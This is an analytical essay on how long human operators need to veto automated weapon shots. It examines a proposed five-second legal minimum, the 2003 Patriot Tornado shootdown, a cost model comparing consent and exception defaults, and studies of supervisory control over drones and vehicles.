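Decision times can't be negative, and a few are very long. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, has this shape. The illustration here uses a median of 8 seconds and a spread (sigma) of 0.6, which puts about two-thirds of decisions between 4.4 and 14.6 seconds. These values are assumed, not measured from any crew. The table gives *s*(*W*) for an operator with these decision times, and for cases that take half or twice as long.

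| Window | Median 4 seconds | Median 8 seconds | Median 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 65% | 22% | 3% |
| 15 seconds | 99% | 85% | 46% |
| 30 seconds | over 99% | 99% | 85% |

With the 8-second median, lengthening the window from 5 seconds to 15 raises the share of decisions made in time by 63 percentage points, and going from 15 to 30 adds only 14. An extra second helps most when the window is about 5 or 6 seconds, close to the most common decision time. Across the columns, no single window suits every decision, because five seconds is usually enough to confirm something obvious but almost never enough for a hard case.

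Variable decision times also make the result in the four-target example worse. A few long decisions raise the average to 9.6 seconds, so three reviews take about 29 seconds on average, which is the whole window. If the times are independent, the operator finishes all three within the window in just under 60 per cent of attempts. The earlier answer of three targets is close to what she manages on a typical attempt, but a commander could not rely on it.

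*s*(*W*) measures only whether the operator decides in time. It counts a hasty approval of a wrong target the same as a correct veto, so it gives an upper limit on how often the operator's judgement can help.

### What experiments have measured

ARI, the policy group whose proposal is discussed below, used studies of drivers because there is little research on how long people take to make decisions with weapons. In these studies, a car drives itself while the driver does something else, until an alert signals that the driver must take over. Like an operator under management by exception, the driver has to understand a situation that a machine has been handling and decide whether to step in.

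Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, measured how quickly people take in a traffic scene. They showed 34 drivers, aged 20 to 31, animated clips of a three-lane road as seen from the driver's seat. Each driver watched 24 clips lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds, with four or six other cars in view. After each clip, they placed the cars on a map of the road and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own, with no time limit.

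Longer clips produced more accurate maps, but the improvement levelled off between 7 and 12 seconds. Judgements of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. In an earlier pilot, seven people pressed a key once they felt they could safely take over. They generally found 12 seconds enough, and the overall minimum was 3 seconds.

Lu and colleagues also summarise driving-simulator studies. In one, drivers looked up from their other task half a second after the alert, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds, and checked the mirrors after about 3 seconds. In another, few drivers with 2 seconds' warning got through a hazard safely, while those with 5 or 8 seconds did considerably better.

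Drivers need longer for hazards they have to anticipate. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared drivers who had 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds' warning with drivers who had been in control throughout. According to Lu and colleagues, the warned drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as the others. Other work suggests that drivers can take 20 to 40 seconds to steady the car fully.

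These results do not give a decision time for a weapon. An operator would be faster than the drivers if she had been following the track before the window opened, and also because her console shows the target's speed as a number, so she needn't estimate it by eye. But the clips measured only how long people needed to look. An operator also has to compare what she sees with her orders, decide, and reach the switch before the window closes. Other work on the console could slow her further. Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* describes a simulator study of 26 drivers in which those busy with a second task took longer to respond.

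Extra time can help people more with hard cases than with easy ones. In a study that Lu and colleagues cite, radiologists who saw an X-ray for a quarter of a second detected 70 per cent of obvious cancers and 30 per cent of subtle ones. With unlimited time, they detected 98 and 74 per cent. A veto window that works well in tests with clear targets may therefore be far too short for ambiguous ones.

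### A legal minimum of five seconds

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that the US Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but specifies no length of time. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article by the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik, argues that an operator can therefore satisfy the directive by merely scanning a recommendation.

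ARI's five-second figure falls between two others that it takes from research on drivers. It argues that people cannot build even minimal awareness of a situation in less than about 3 seconds, and that more time brings diminishing returns after about 7 seconds. Lu and colleagues, whom ARI cites, support a range of 7 to 12 seconds for the layout of a scene and a longer time for relative speed, so ARI's 7 seconds is the bottom of their range for layout. They did not test a 5-second clip. Their study makes it plausible that 5 seconds is better than 1 or 3, but it doesn't identify 5 as a threshold for sound judgement. ARI calls 5 seconds a conservative minimum and accepts that operators also need training and well-designed displays.

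ARI bases its upper limit on research into combat identification, the task of telling friend from foe. It cites Bryant and Smith (2011), *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, for the finding that delays of roughly 10 seconds in updating positions made identification significantly worse. Blue-force tracking displays the reported positions of friendly forces. As ARI describes it, the finding concerns how old the information on the screen is. An operator who deliberates for 10 seconds while the display keeps updating still sees current information, so the finding gives no reason to cap the time for review.

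#### The Tornado crew's ten seconds

ARI's main combat example is the 2003 Tornado shootdown. ARI states that the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds between detecting the target and the missile's impact, and cites Hawley's *Patriot Wars*, but that paper gives no such figure. The closest thing in it is General Vane's remark about "one minute of panic", which describes the job in general.

The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry put the crew's decision time at about one minute, according to the Ministry of Defence. The board had good evidence for this, including the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and US witnesses, and it exchanged information with the US Army's investigators. The American Forces Press Service's report on Central Command's findings doesn't include a decision time.

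Cummings and colleagues give a third figure: Patriot operators had approximately 15 seconds to veto a computer's solution. They cite a 2003 report by the Army's 32nd air and missile defence command, and they apply the figure to the system in general without timing either shootdown. The figures may measure different intervals, since a crew could watch a track for a minute and have a much shorter countdown within that minute. "Less than ten seconds" also resembles how long the F/A-18 pilot's father said his son had between seeing the launch and the impact. ARI may have confused the two cases, though nothing in its text confirms this.

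For the Tornado, the inquiry's figure of one minute is the best supported. ARI uses the shootdown to argue that a crew with so little time can only witness the machine's decision. But by that figure, the crew had twelve times the proposed five-second minimum and still fired, so the rule would not have given them any more time. ARI says its example does not prove that five seconds would have prevented the shootdown, but it also argues that a window of less than ten seconds was too short for a trained operator to override the system. If that were right, five seconds would also be too short.

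#### Exemptions and waivers

The proposed minimum would cover lethal decisions about people or platforms, such as vehicles and ships, when time is not critical. ARI would exempt defences against incoming munitions. Its examples are active protection systems such as Trophy and Iron Fist, which stop anti-tank weapons within milliseconds, and guns that shoot down rockets and mortar rounds within seconds of detection. An operator could not review each shot, so a compulsory delay would disable the defence.

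ARI's list also includes the much wider category of "other inbound intercepts". The target in the hypothetical case would probably fall into it if it were a missile, even though the operator has 29 seconds. A 5-second delay in that case would not hurt the defence, as long as it wanted only one shot. The exemption would be narrower if it depended on the time available for a particular shot instead of the type of target.

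The system can also get the type of target wrong, as Patriot did when it labelled the tracks in both 2003 shootdowns as missiles. If the exemption depends on the system's label, mislabelling an aircraft as a missile would both endanger it and remove the five seconds meant to protect it. ARI does not explain who would determine that a target is an incoming munition, or how.

Commanders could also waive the minimum when a mission required it, if Congress was notified. ARI models this on the notice Congress already receives about covert action and cyber operations. The proposal does not specify whether notice must come before the waiver takes effect, how long a waiver may last, or whether it may cover a whole campaign. A standing waiver for a theatre of war would suspend the rule where the weapons are in use, a much larger exception than a waiver for one mission.

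ARI concedes that the delay could put US forces at a disadvantage against opponents whose weapons fire at machine speed. It answers that US systems already work with delays, such as slow data links. But a slow link delays word of the target reaching the operator, so it shortens the veto window instead of providing one. A better answer is that the disadvantage depends on the geometry of the engagement, and is small when the launch can wait. If the last useful launch is only 4 seconds away, as with the 2,000 m/s target, the weapon would have to fire late, accept a closer interception, or operate under a waiver.

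#### A longer delay with the same default

ARI claims that its minimum of five seconds before a weapon fires would make semi-autonomous operation the legal baseline. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that stops and waits for human approval, which is management by consent. But a mandatory delay does not require anyone to approve the shot, and ARI never specifies what the weapon should do if nobody has answered when the five seconds expire.

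Under management by consent, the weapon would keep waiting for approval after the five-second minimum had passed. The minimum would act as a cooling-off period, preventing an operator from approving a recommendation the moment it appears. This would help the naval officer in the opening scene of Viteznik's article, who has time to read a 94 per cent confidence score but not to question it, and authorises the strike. However, she could still wait out the five seconds and approve the strike without thinking.

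Under management by exception, the weapon could fire as soon as the five-second minimum had passed and still comply with the rule. With the illustrative median decision time of 8 seconds, the operator would reach a decision in 22 per cent of cases. In the other 78 per cent, the weapon would fire before she had finished her review. To make consent the baseline, Congress would have to require the operator's approval for each shot as well as a minimum time to consider it.

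## What happens when nobody answers

When an operator does not answer in time, a weapon under management by consent does not fire and may let a missile through, while one under management by exception fires and may shoot down a friendly aircraft. Choosing between the two defaults means comparing how often each error occurs and how bad it is.

### A model of the two defaults

The small model below is an illustration, and its numbers do not describe any actual weapon. It counts two kinds of error. A wrongful shot is a shot at an invalid target, such as a friendly aircraft or a false radar track. A missed threat is a real threat that the weapon fails to engage. The model has three quantities:

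- *p* is the share of proposed targets that are invalid.
- *s* is the chance that the operator reaches a decision in time, which depends on the length of the veto window.
- *c* is the chance that a decision reached in time is right.

Under management by exception, an operator who decides to let a shot go ahead counts as having answered, even if she presses nothing. We assume in the model that neither *s* nor *c* depends on whether the target is real or invalid, or on which arrangement is used.

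Under management by consent, the weapon fires at an invalid target only if the operator approves it in time. Under management by exception, it fires at every invalid target unless she vetoes it in time. Valid targets therefore escape under consent whenever she doesn't approve them in time, but under exception only when she vetoes them in time.

| Error, as a share of all proposals | Management by consent | Management by exception |
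|---|---|---|
| Wrongful shots | *p*·*s*·(1 − *c*) | *p*·(1 − *s*·*c*) |
| Missed threats | (1 − *p*)·(1 − *s*·*c*) | (1 − *p*)·*s*·(1 − *c*) |

An answer has the same effect under both arrangements, so they differ only in what happens to proposals that nobody answers. Management by exception produces *p*(1 − *s*) more wrongful shots and (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) fewer missed threats than management by consent. *c* cancels when one column is subtracted from the other.

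Suppose the system makes 1,000 proposals, with *p* = 0.02, *s* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.9. Then 20 of the targets are invalid and 980 are real threats. The operator fails to answer 400 proposals in time, of which 8 are for invalid targets and 392 are for real threats.

| Errors per 1,000 proposals | Management by consent | Management by exception |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful shots | 1.2 | 9.2 |
| Missed threats | about 451 | about 59 |

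Management by exception stops 49 more threats for each wrongful shot it adds. It is therefore better unless a wrongful shot is more than 49 times as bad as a missed threat. This break-even point is (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the share of the added shots that are wrongful.

If only lives counted, and each missed missile killed three people on average, management by consent and management by exception would do equal harm if each mistaken shot killed an average of 147 people. Management by exception would do less harm if the mistaken shots hit fighters with one or two people aboard, but more if they hit airliners carrying 200.

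The break-even point does not depend on *s* or *c*. A longer veto window leaves fewer proposals unanswered, so the choice of default matters less, but the same default is still better.

The operator's accuracy does matter to a different choice, which is whether to give her a say at all. A weapon that fired at all 1,000 targets would make 20 wrongful shots and miss nothing. Adding a veto would prevent 10.8 of those shots, but mistaken vetoes would let 58.8 threats through, or about 5.4 for each wrongful shot prevented. At the other extreme, a weapon under management by consent stops about 529 threats at the price of 1.2 wrongful shots, or 441 threats for each. With these numbers, the least harmful arrangement is:

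| Cost of a wrongful shot, in missed threats | Least harmful arrangement |
|---|---|
| Below 5.4 | Fire at every proposed target |
| 5.4 to 49 | Management by exception |
| 49 to 441 | Management by consent |
| Above 441 | Never fire |

### What moves the break-even point

The share of invalid targets, *p*, affects the result most and is hard to know in advance. In the 2003 Iraq war, two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot batteries hit friendly aircraft. If 2 in 11 proposals were invalid, the break-even point would fall from 49 to 4.5. With only 11 cases, however, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share runs from about 2 to 52 per cent, which puts the break-even point between about 43 and just under 1. Engagements also differ from proposals, because crews may have rejected some invalid targets before firing.

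The value of *p* also depends on how the designers set the system's criteria. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, an analysis of driver-assistance systems, note that engineers tend to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer real dangers. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles also made false alarms more likely, because they were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The same software will produce a higher *p* when hundreds of friendly aircraft are returning to base than during a missile attack in otherwise empty airspace, so a default that suits one situation may be wrong for the other.

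Strictly, the break-even point depends on the share of invalid targets among the *unanswered* proposals. Mislabelled targets may well take longer to judge than real ones. In the earlier illustration, doubling the median decision time nearly halved the share of decisions made within 15 seconds. If the share of invalid targets judged within 15 seconds fell similarly, the break-even point would drop from 49 to 28.

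The model's main weakness is its assumption that *s* and *c* are the same under both arrangements. An operator may pay less attention when the weapon can fire without her, or more attention because a shot is about to happen. Under management by consent, she may hurry to answer everything and make more mistakes. If her behaviour differs between the arrangements, so do the results of the proposals she answers, and *s* and *c* then affect the break-even point. The table shows some hypothetical changes, each made separately to the original example.

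| Change | Wrongful shots that exception adds | Missed threats that exception removes | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 392 | 49 |
| 2 in 11 targets are invalid | 73 | 327 | 4.5 |
| Operator answers only 30% of invalid targets in time | 14 | 392 | 28 |
| Under exception, operator answers 30% of proposals in time | 13.4 | 421 | 31 |
| Under exception, operator answers 80% of proposals in time | 4.4 | 372 | 85 |
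| Under consent, operator answers 90% in time but is right only 80% of the time | 5.6 | 216 | 38.5 |

The changes in behaviour move the break-even point in both directions, so to choose a default, a commander would need to know *p*, the costs, and how operators behave under each arrangement.

### Whose decision is an expired timer?

When a veto window closes without an answer, the weapon fires at a target that no person has approved. People disagree about who made that decision. Some hold that the machine decides on each shot, so the timer is a case of system-invoked authority. Others hold that the person who chose the mode had already delegated the decision.

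Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba, gives the first view some support in *Adaptive Automation* (2003), a chapter on systems that reassign tasks between people and machines during operation. In one type of system, a task passes to the automation when a critical event occurs. A veto timer fits this description if the critical event is the operator not answering within, say, 20 seconds. Inagaki also writes that an operator remains the final authority only up to level 5 of the ten-level scale, so not under management by exception.

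His chapter distinguishes "executive logic", in which the computer prepares an action and a person approves it, from "emergency logic", in which the automation acts without a person starting the action or intervening. Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air-defence system, has modes of both types. In its "automatic special" mode, the system prepares the weapon but an operator must press the fire button. In its fully automated mode, the system defends the ship without the operator, because a person may not have time to complete the necessary actions. Management by exception falls between the two, since a person can intervene but does not have to.

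The argument for prior delegation is that an operator who selects automatic mode has already, as Hawley and colleagues put it, traded control to the computer, so the timer only carries out her instruction. She can also know exactly when the machine will gain the power to fire. That would be harder if the system took over when it detected signs of overload, such as changes in her heart rate or pupils, a method Inagaki also discusses.

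One practical reason to delegate in advance is that an operator facing a large attack may be too busy to switch the weapon to automatic. Inagaki quotes the engineer William Rouse, who observed that people have few resources left for dealing with an automated aid when they need it most. Inagaki also summarises experiments in which people had several tasks at once and either they or the computer turned on the automation. Leaving it to the person seemed less beneficial when the workload could change abruptly, and tired people were less likely to turn on the automation even when they were supposed to. Another experiment found a slight disadvantage when the computer made the switch.

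The two views describe different acts. The person who selects automatic mode sets a rule for targets she has not yet seen, and the machine later applies it to a particular target. Engagement authority concerns a particular target, so the machine exercises that authority at the moment of the shot. Prior delegation explains how the machine got the authority, but it does not mean that a person judged the target. In the example of 1,000 proposals, the person who chooses management by exception can expect eight more wrongful shots, but she cannot know which aircraft they will hit.

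Choosing management by consent is arguably also a decision about unseen targets. In the same example it lets 392 more threats through, and nobody would say that the machine decided to spare each of them. A person chooses the rule in both cases, but to fire, the machine has to treat a particular track as hostile, and under management by exception its own classification may be the only basis for this. It can hold fire without classifying the track.

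Prior delegation also fails as an explanation when the person whose act releases the weapon does not know, or has forgotten, what mode it is in. The tactical director was in this position in Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown. Whoever had set the batteries to automatic had delegated authority to the system, but the director restored that authority by accident when he took the launchers off standby, so he had not delegated the decision to fire.

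### Inagaki's argument from rejected take-offs

Even if an expired timer does give the machine authority, that may be safer. Inagaki has made the most developed argument for this, using the example of the decision to abandon an airliner's take-off. An early version is his paper in Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), the proceedings of a 1998 conference.

When an engine fails during the take-off run, the pilot must either stop or take off on the remaining power. He should stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1. At V1 or above, he should continue because too little runway may remain for stopping. He has only a second or two to notice the warning, understand it, decide, and begin to act.

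Pilots reject about one take-off in 3,000, and one in 1,000 of those rejected take-offs ends in an overrun accident or incident. That is roughly one overrun in three million take-offs. In 58 per cent of the overruns, the pilot began stopping at a speed above V1. Inagaki cites an estimate that pilots could have avoided 80 per cent of the accidents by continuing the take-off or by stopping correctly.

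Inagaki's model compares the expected loss when an automated system decides how to respond to an engine warning with the expected loss when a pilot decides. The warning may be false, and the pilot takes time to respond and may misjudge it or be unable to tell whether it is true. Inagaki considers two policies for a pilot who cannot tell. A trustful pilot assumes that the engine has failed, and a distrustful one assumes that it is working.

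| When the warning sounds | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| Far below V1 | The pilot |
| Closer to V1 | Depends on the circumstances |
| Almost at V1, when only the automation can begin stopping in time | Depends on the circumstances |
| Almost at V1, when neither can begin stopping in time | The automation |

In the last case, the engine fails before V1, so the pilot may not realise that it is too late to stop. He therefore does worse than the automation, which always continues the take-off. Inagaki concludes that designers should neither fully automate the decision nor always leave it to the pilot.

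Changing the display can remove part of the automation's advantage. An "engine failure" message means stop at one speed and continue at another, so the pilot has to interpret it. If the display shows "Go" instead, the model's pilot does as well as the automation in the last case, though not always in the case where only the automation is fast enough to stop. In later experiments, Inagaki and two colleagues found that decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass to the machine.

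Inagaki's conference paper also reports an experiment in which 30 students ran a simulated heating plant whose pipes sometimes leaked or broke. Depending on the group, all, 90 per cent or 70 per cent of the computer's warnings were correct. In one mode the computer only gave warnings and advice, while in the other it could send a repair crew or shut down the plant without an instruction. The students had far more accidents when the computer could only advise. However, unnecessary shutdowns became more likely as the warnings became less reliable, and Inagaki concluded that people should keep control to avoid such shutdowns. An unnecessary shutdown is the experiment's nearest equivalent to a wrongful shot, because both are drastic actions caused by a false warning.

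### How far the argument applies to weapons

Inagaki's case for the automation is strongest when it is too late to stop the aircraft. By then, continuing is the right choice whether the engine has failed or the warning is false, so the automation can choose correctly without resolving the uncertainty. This doesn't work for a weapon, because whether it should fire depends on what the target is, and that may be uncertain. A better message wouldn't help in the same way either. Changing "hostile" to "fire" on the operator's screen would make the recommendation clearer but give her no new information about the target.

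Lack of time can decide whether an airliner's pilot or its automation should have authority, but it has a different effect in the model of the two defaults. There, a shorter veto window lowers *s* and leaves more proposals unanswered, which increases the harm from choosing the wrong default. It does not change the break-even point as long as it affects real and invalid targets equally, so it does not help determine which default is wrong.

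The argument does apply well where nearly every proposed target is a real threat. If only one proposed target in 1,000 were invalid, a wrongful shot would have to do more than 999 times as much harm as a missed threat for management by consent to be the better choice. Safeguard, the nuclear missile defense system whose logic was reused in Patriot, came closer to this condition because few friendly objects fly at the edge of space.

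In all the cases in Inagaki's model, however, a pilot who could not tell whether the warning was true did no worse by distrusting it than by trusting it. Management by exception resembles trusting the warning, since the weapon acts on its label if the operator is still unsure. This does not prove that consent is better for weapons, because the result depends on the consequences of error in a take-off. But it means that support for machine authority in one phase of a take-off does not extend to acting on every unresolved warning.

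The harm also falls on different people. A needless high-speed stop and a failure to stop in time both endanger the people on the same aircraft, so it makes sense to add up the expected harm from each option and choose the smaller total. With a weapon, a missed threat harms the people the weapon defends, but a wrongful shot may kill people outside that group, such as the Tornado's crew, who had no say in how the battery was set. Using a break-even point of 49 therefore requires someone to decide how much risk to impose on one group to protect another.

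Inagaki and Sheridan analysed a case that looks closer to an expired timer, in which the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does nothing. The computer can either warn the driver or apply the brakes itself. A warning prevents an accident only if the computer recognises the danger and the driver's inaction, and the driver then responds. Automatic braking works without the driver's response. As an illustration, if the computer recognised both the danger and the inaction 95 per cent of the time, and drivers responded to 80 per cent of warnings, warnings would prevent 76 per cent of the accidents and automatic braking 95 per cent. When the road is safe, the computer is as likely to brake by mistake as to give a false warning, but Inagaki and Sheridan point out that mistaken braking is worse because another car may hit the vehicle from behind.

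Inagaki and Sheridan cite driving-simulator experiments in which drivers readily accepted a computer that braked when they had failed to, but were less willing to accept one that blocked a lane change they wanted to make. The experimenters assumed that the computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may more easily accept a machine that does what they could not or did not do than one that stops them from doing what they want.

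When a timer expires, a silent operator may still be studying a track she doubts. If the weapon then acts, it overrides her doubts before she has decided. This seems harder to accept than automatic braking in a car, which also does what a person failed to do, because a driver who has not reacted to a braking car ahead has probably not noticed it. The car's computer can also measure whether the driver is pressing the brake, while the timer registers only that the operator has not answered, not why.

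Inagaki's conference paper also proposes a level 6.5, at which the computer tells the operator what it is about to do and then does it, with no veto. He suggests it for safety actions under extreme time pressure, so that the operator is at least not surprised. Some weapons that nominally offer a veto would work almost the same way. In the earlier example, a target flying at 2,000 metres a second left a veto window of 4 seconds. An operator with a median decision time of 8 seconds, and the same spread as before, would decide within that window only about 12 per cent of the time.

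## How operators perform when they hold a veto

The model of the two defaults assumes that operators are equally quick and accurate under management by consent and management by exception, but research on supervisory control gives reasons to doubt this. An operator has to notice a reason to stop a shot before she can veto it, and people who supervise a machine that usually works often notice late or not at all. The few experiments that bear directly on the choice between consent and exception are small, and their results conflict.

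### Why operators notice late

People become less attentive during long, uneventful watches. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer moving round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. An operator who holds a veto has a similar task when watching for one wrong shot among many right ones.

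Even experienced operators can find monitoring hard. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, tested five reservists who had operated military drones for four to seven years. Each supervised five simulated drones on a screen that showed only one at a time, comparing 13 health readings per drone with a paper checklist. Checking a single drone took 5 minutes. The operators needed 3 minutes on average to notice that a drone had left its route and 13 minutes to find the source of a fault. Within an hour, they called the work exhausting.

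The researchers then put all the drones on the screen together and marked any reading that was out of range. Operators spotted most faults in about 5 seconds, even with ten drones, but they got no faster at finding the source of a fault or noticing a wrong route. The marks showed them where to look, but they still had to diagnose the problem themselves. A veto box has the same limitation, since it shows that a shot is coming but the operator still has to work out whether the target is a friendly aircraft.

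Supervisors can also lose situation awareness, which researchers usually divide into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, modelled how many drones one operator could control. They estimated that delays from lost awareness cut the operator's capacity by 36 per cent even under management by exception, which should remove much of the routine work.

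Reliable automation can make people check less. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises US Air Force experiments in which software helped people assign tasks to drones and plan their routes. In one experiment, participants with a highly automated route planner missed an error it made after a run of correct routes. The planner's reliability made less difference to participants who did more of the work themselves.

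In an earlier experiment in the series, participants instead took longer to finish the routing task when automation was high, because they were verifying an aid that was sometimes wrong. Either reaction could defeat a veto, since an operator who stops checking lets a wrongful shot go ahead, and one who checks everything carefully may still be checking when the veto window closes.

### Too early to justify, too late to carry out

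An operator who notices something odd still has to decide when to act. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) examined this decision in air traffic control. Planners wanted pilots to choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, with controllers stepping in only in exceptional situations.

Nobody had built such a system yet, so Dekker and Woods made up an incident that could happen under one. They gathered four working controllers, who averaged almost 14 years' experience, an airline dispatcher and a pilot. The group studied the planned rules and then worked through the incident on still images of a radar screen, with no time limit. In the incident, two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft reported that it was starting to climb. Its radio and altitude reporting then failed, so nobody knew how high it was or where it would go.

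One controller proposed taking command of all the incoming aircraft and keeping them five miles apart. The others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and might waste half the airspace. Another idea was to have every pilot announce each manoeuvre in advance, but a controller busy with the emergency could not have listened to them all. Taking command of only the leading aircraft might have steered them into the ones behind. A general warning seemed of little use because nobody could predict what the silent aircraft would do. The group never agreed, and one controller eventually asked whether they had to do anything.

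Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. Controllers who intervene early have little evidence to justify overriding the pilots, and have to restrict many aircraft because they can't tell which are in danger. Waiting gives them more information but less time, and they then have to take over while the situation is getting worse. Other staged incidents in the series, such as thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure, produced the same double bind.

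An operator with a veto has an easier choice in that she doesn't have to design a response and can only stop the shot. But she still has to decide when to act. Early in the time allowed for a veto, she may have only a vague doubt to weigh against the computer's definite classification of the target. By the time she has better evidence, the missile may already have been fired.

According to Dekker and Woods, adding an alarm does not solve the problem, because designers then have to decide how serious a situation must get before the alarm sounds. If the threshold is low, the alarm sounds before the operator has much evidence to judge by, and if it is high, the situation is already deteriorating when the operator takes over. A weapon's countdown is arguably a worse cue than an alarm with either threshold, because it starts when the computer is ready to fire, whether or not there is any sign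 of a mistake.

Dekker and Woods also cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors frequently let faults get worse. The supervisors could see little of what the automatic controls were doing and didn't know how their own actions would interfere with the controls' response to a fault.

The air-traffic study closely examined how a few experts reasoned, but it did not measure how often they would fail. It had no comparison group working under present-day rules, so it cannot separate the difficulty caused by management by exception from the difficulty of the emergency itself. Still, the group's indecision is more striking because they had no time limit, whereas an actual controller would have had to decide while the aircraft kept moving. Dekker and Woods argue that neither training nor experience could remove the double bind. This is plausible, since training doesn't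 create evidence that has yet to appear, but they did not test it.

### One result for consent, and one tie

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper directly compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception. Their 12 participants controlled one, two or four simulated drones that were searching for targets, and the computer's advice was correct either every time or 95 per cent of the time. According to Porat and colleagues, management by consent had clear performance advantages over both alternatives. Cummings and Mitchell report that it also gave operators the best situation awareness.

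Neither summary gives the size of the advantage. A large difference in how many of the computer's mistakes people caught would be a strong reason to choose a default for a weapon, but a few seconds saved on a search would not. Such mistakes were also rare by design, because the advice was 95 per cent correct. At that rate an operator meets one error in every 20 recommendations on average, so 12 people would need to handle a great many recommendations before anyone could estimate how often they miss an error.

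Ruff, Calhoun and Draper ran a follow-up, published in 2004, that found no difference between management by consent and management by exception, according to Cummings and Mitchell. The first result may have been a fluke or depended on details of the first simulation, or the second experiment may have been too small to detect a real effect. Together, the two studies offer some support for consent, but not enough to settle the choice even for drones.

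### Four drones and a 30-second veto

The most fully documented experiment with a weapon veto is the simulation in which one person supervised four drones on a mission against enemy air defences. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes it at much greater length than Cummings and Mitchell's later article.

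The 12 participants were between 20 and 42 years old. Nine were Air Force officers or officer cadets, and nine had some experience as pilots, averaging about 120 hours. None had operated a drone, apart from limited use of remote-controlled model planes. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes and then completed two 30-minute sessions, each with 19 targets to destroy. Unexpected events, such as a new threat or a failing drone, forced them to change the plan 7 times in the quieter session and 13 times in the busier one. The simulation ran about four times faster than an actual strike.

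The researchers divided the participants into four groups of three, and each group used a different version of the computer support.

| Version | Help from the computer | Who arms and fires |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Times and targets in a table | Operator |
| Passive | The same information on a coloured timeline | Operator |
| Active | The timeline, with warnings of busy periods and suggested delays | Operator |
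| Super active | The timeline | Computer, unless the operator vetoes the action |

The super active version is management by exception. The four versions correspond to levels 1, 2, 4 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Mitchell and colleagues left out level 5, management by consent, because they considered it similar to level 6. This was reasonable for studying how automation affects workload and delays, but it removed the comparison between consent and exception, which matters most for choosing a default.

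Cummings and Mitchell treat the active version as the closest equivalent to consent and note that it performed worst. The comparison is misleading because the active version suggested changes to the schedule and never prepared a shot for the operator to approve. It did badly because its warnings about busy periods far ahead tempted people to rearrange the whole schedule while their drones needed attention. That is a problem with planning aids and has little to do with asking for approval before firing.

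#### Scores and delays

The researchers scored each session from 0 to 1,000, mainly for destroying the right targets, and took off points for hitting the wrong ones. In the quieter session, the four groups scored about the same. In the busier one, the management-by-exception group scored significantly higher than the active group but not significantly higher than the manual or passive groups, so the results did not show that automatic firing was better than firing by hand.

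Mitchell and colleagues also measured how long drones waited for the operator. Across all the groups, at least one drone was waiting for almost 6 minutes of an average 30-minute session. Operators' failure to notice that a drone needed attention accounted for 63 per cent of the waiting in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one. Operators with more of these lapses scored much lower (a correlation of −0.89). Part of that correlation comes from how the two were measured, because a missed target both lowered the score and added 30 seconds of waiting time.

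The management-by-exception group had the shortest delays overall, but its members answered questions from their simulated commanders about as slowly as the manual group, and more slowly than the passive and active groups. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people who no longer fired the weapons themselves had to work harder mentally to keep up with events. If so, automatic firing did not free much of the attention an operator needs to use her veto.

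When the busier session overwhelmed them, some operators concentrated on a few drones and neglected the rest, while others tried to manage all four and missed most of their deadlines. Concentrating on a few drones worked better. In one session, the operator left a drone circling over a target for more than seven minutes but kept two others close to their ideal routes. This strategy is riskier under management by exception, because a neglected drone still attacks whatever is on its list, including a target that the operator should have cancelled.

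#### Situation awareness

The management-by-exception group received the best ratings for understanding the current situation, but did no better at anticipating what would happen next. Mitchell and colleagues explain that these operators had fewer tasks, so they had more time to look at the map but were less involved in the mission.

The first finding is doubtful because of how the researchers measured awareness. They rated operators' understanding of the current situation partly by how long drones waited at targets because the operator had lost track of them. In the other three versions, this happened when an operator forgot to arm or fire. Under management by exception, the computer armed and fired by itself, so an operator who lost track of a drone was less likely to leave it waiting. The group's good rating may therefore be partly due to the computer.

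The two accounts of the experiment also disagree about how awareness was measured. Mitchell and colleagues asked participants questions during the sessions to test their awareness, but dropped the results because they did not match the observers' ratings. Cummings and Mitchell report the same statistical values but attribute them to the questions. Mitchell and colleagues explain in detail how the ratings replaced the questions, so their longer account is more likely to be right.

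#### Wrongful shots

During each session, headquarters removed some targets from the list. Each removal triggered a red message and an audible alert. Letting a drone fire at a removed target counted as a wrongful shot. Each operator was supposed to face three removals in the busier session and two in the quieter one, but the actual number varied with how the session went.

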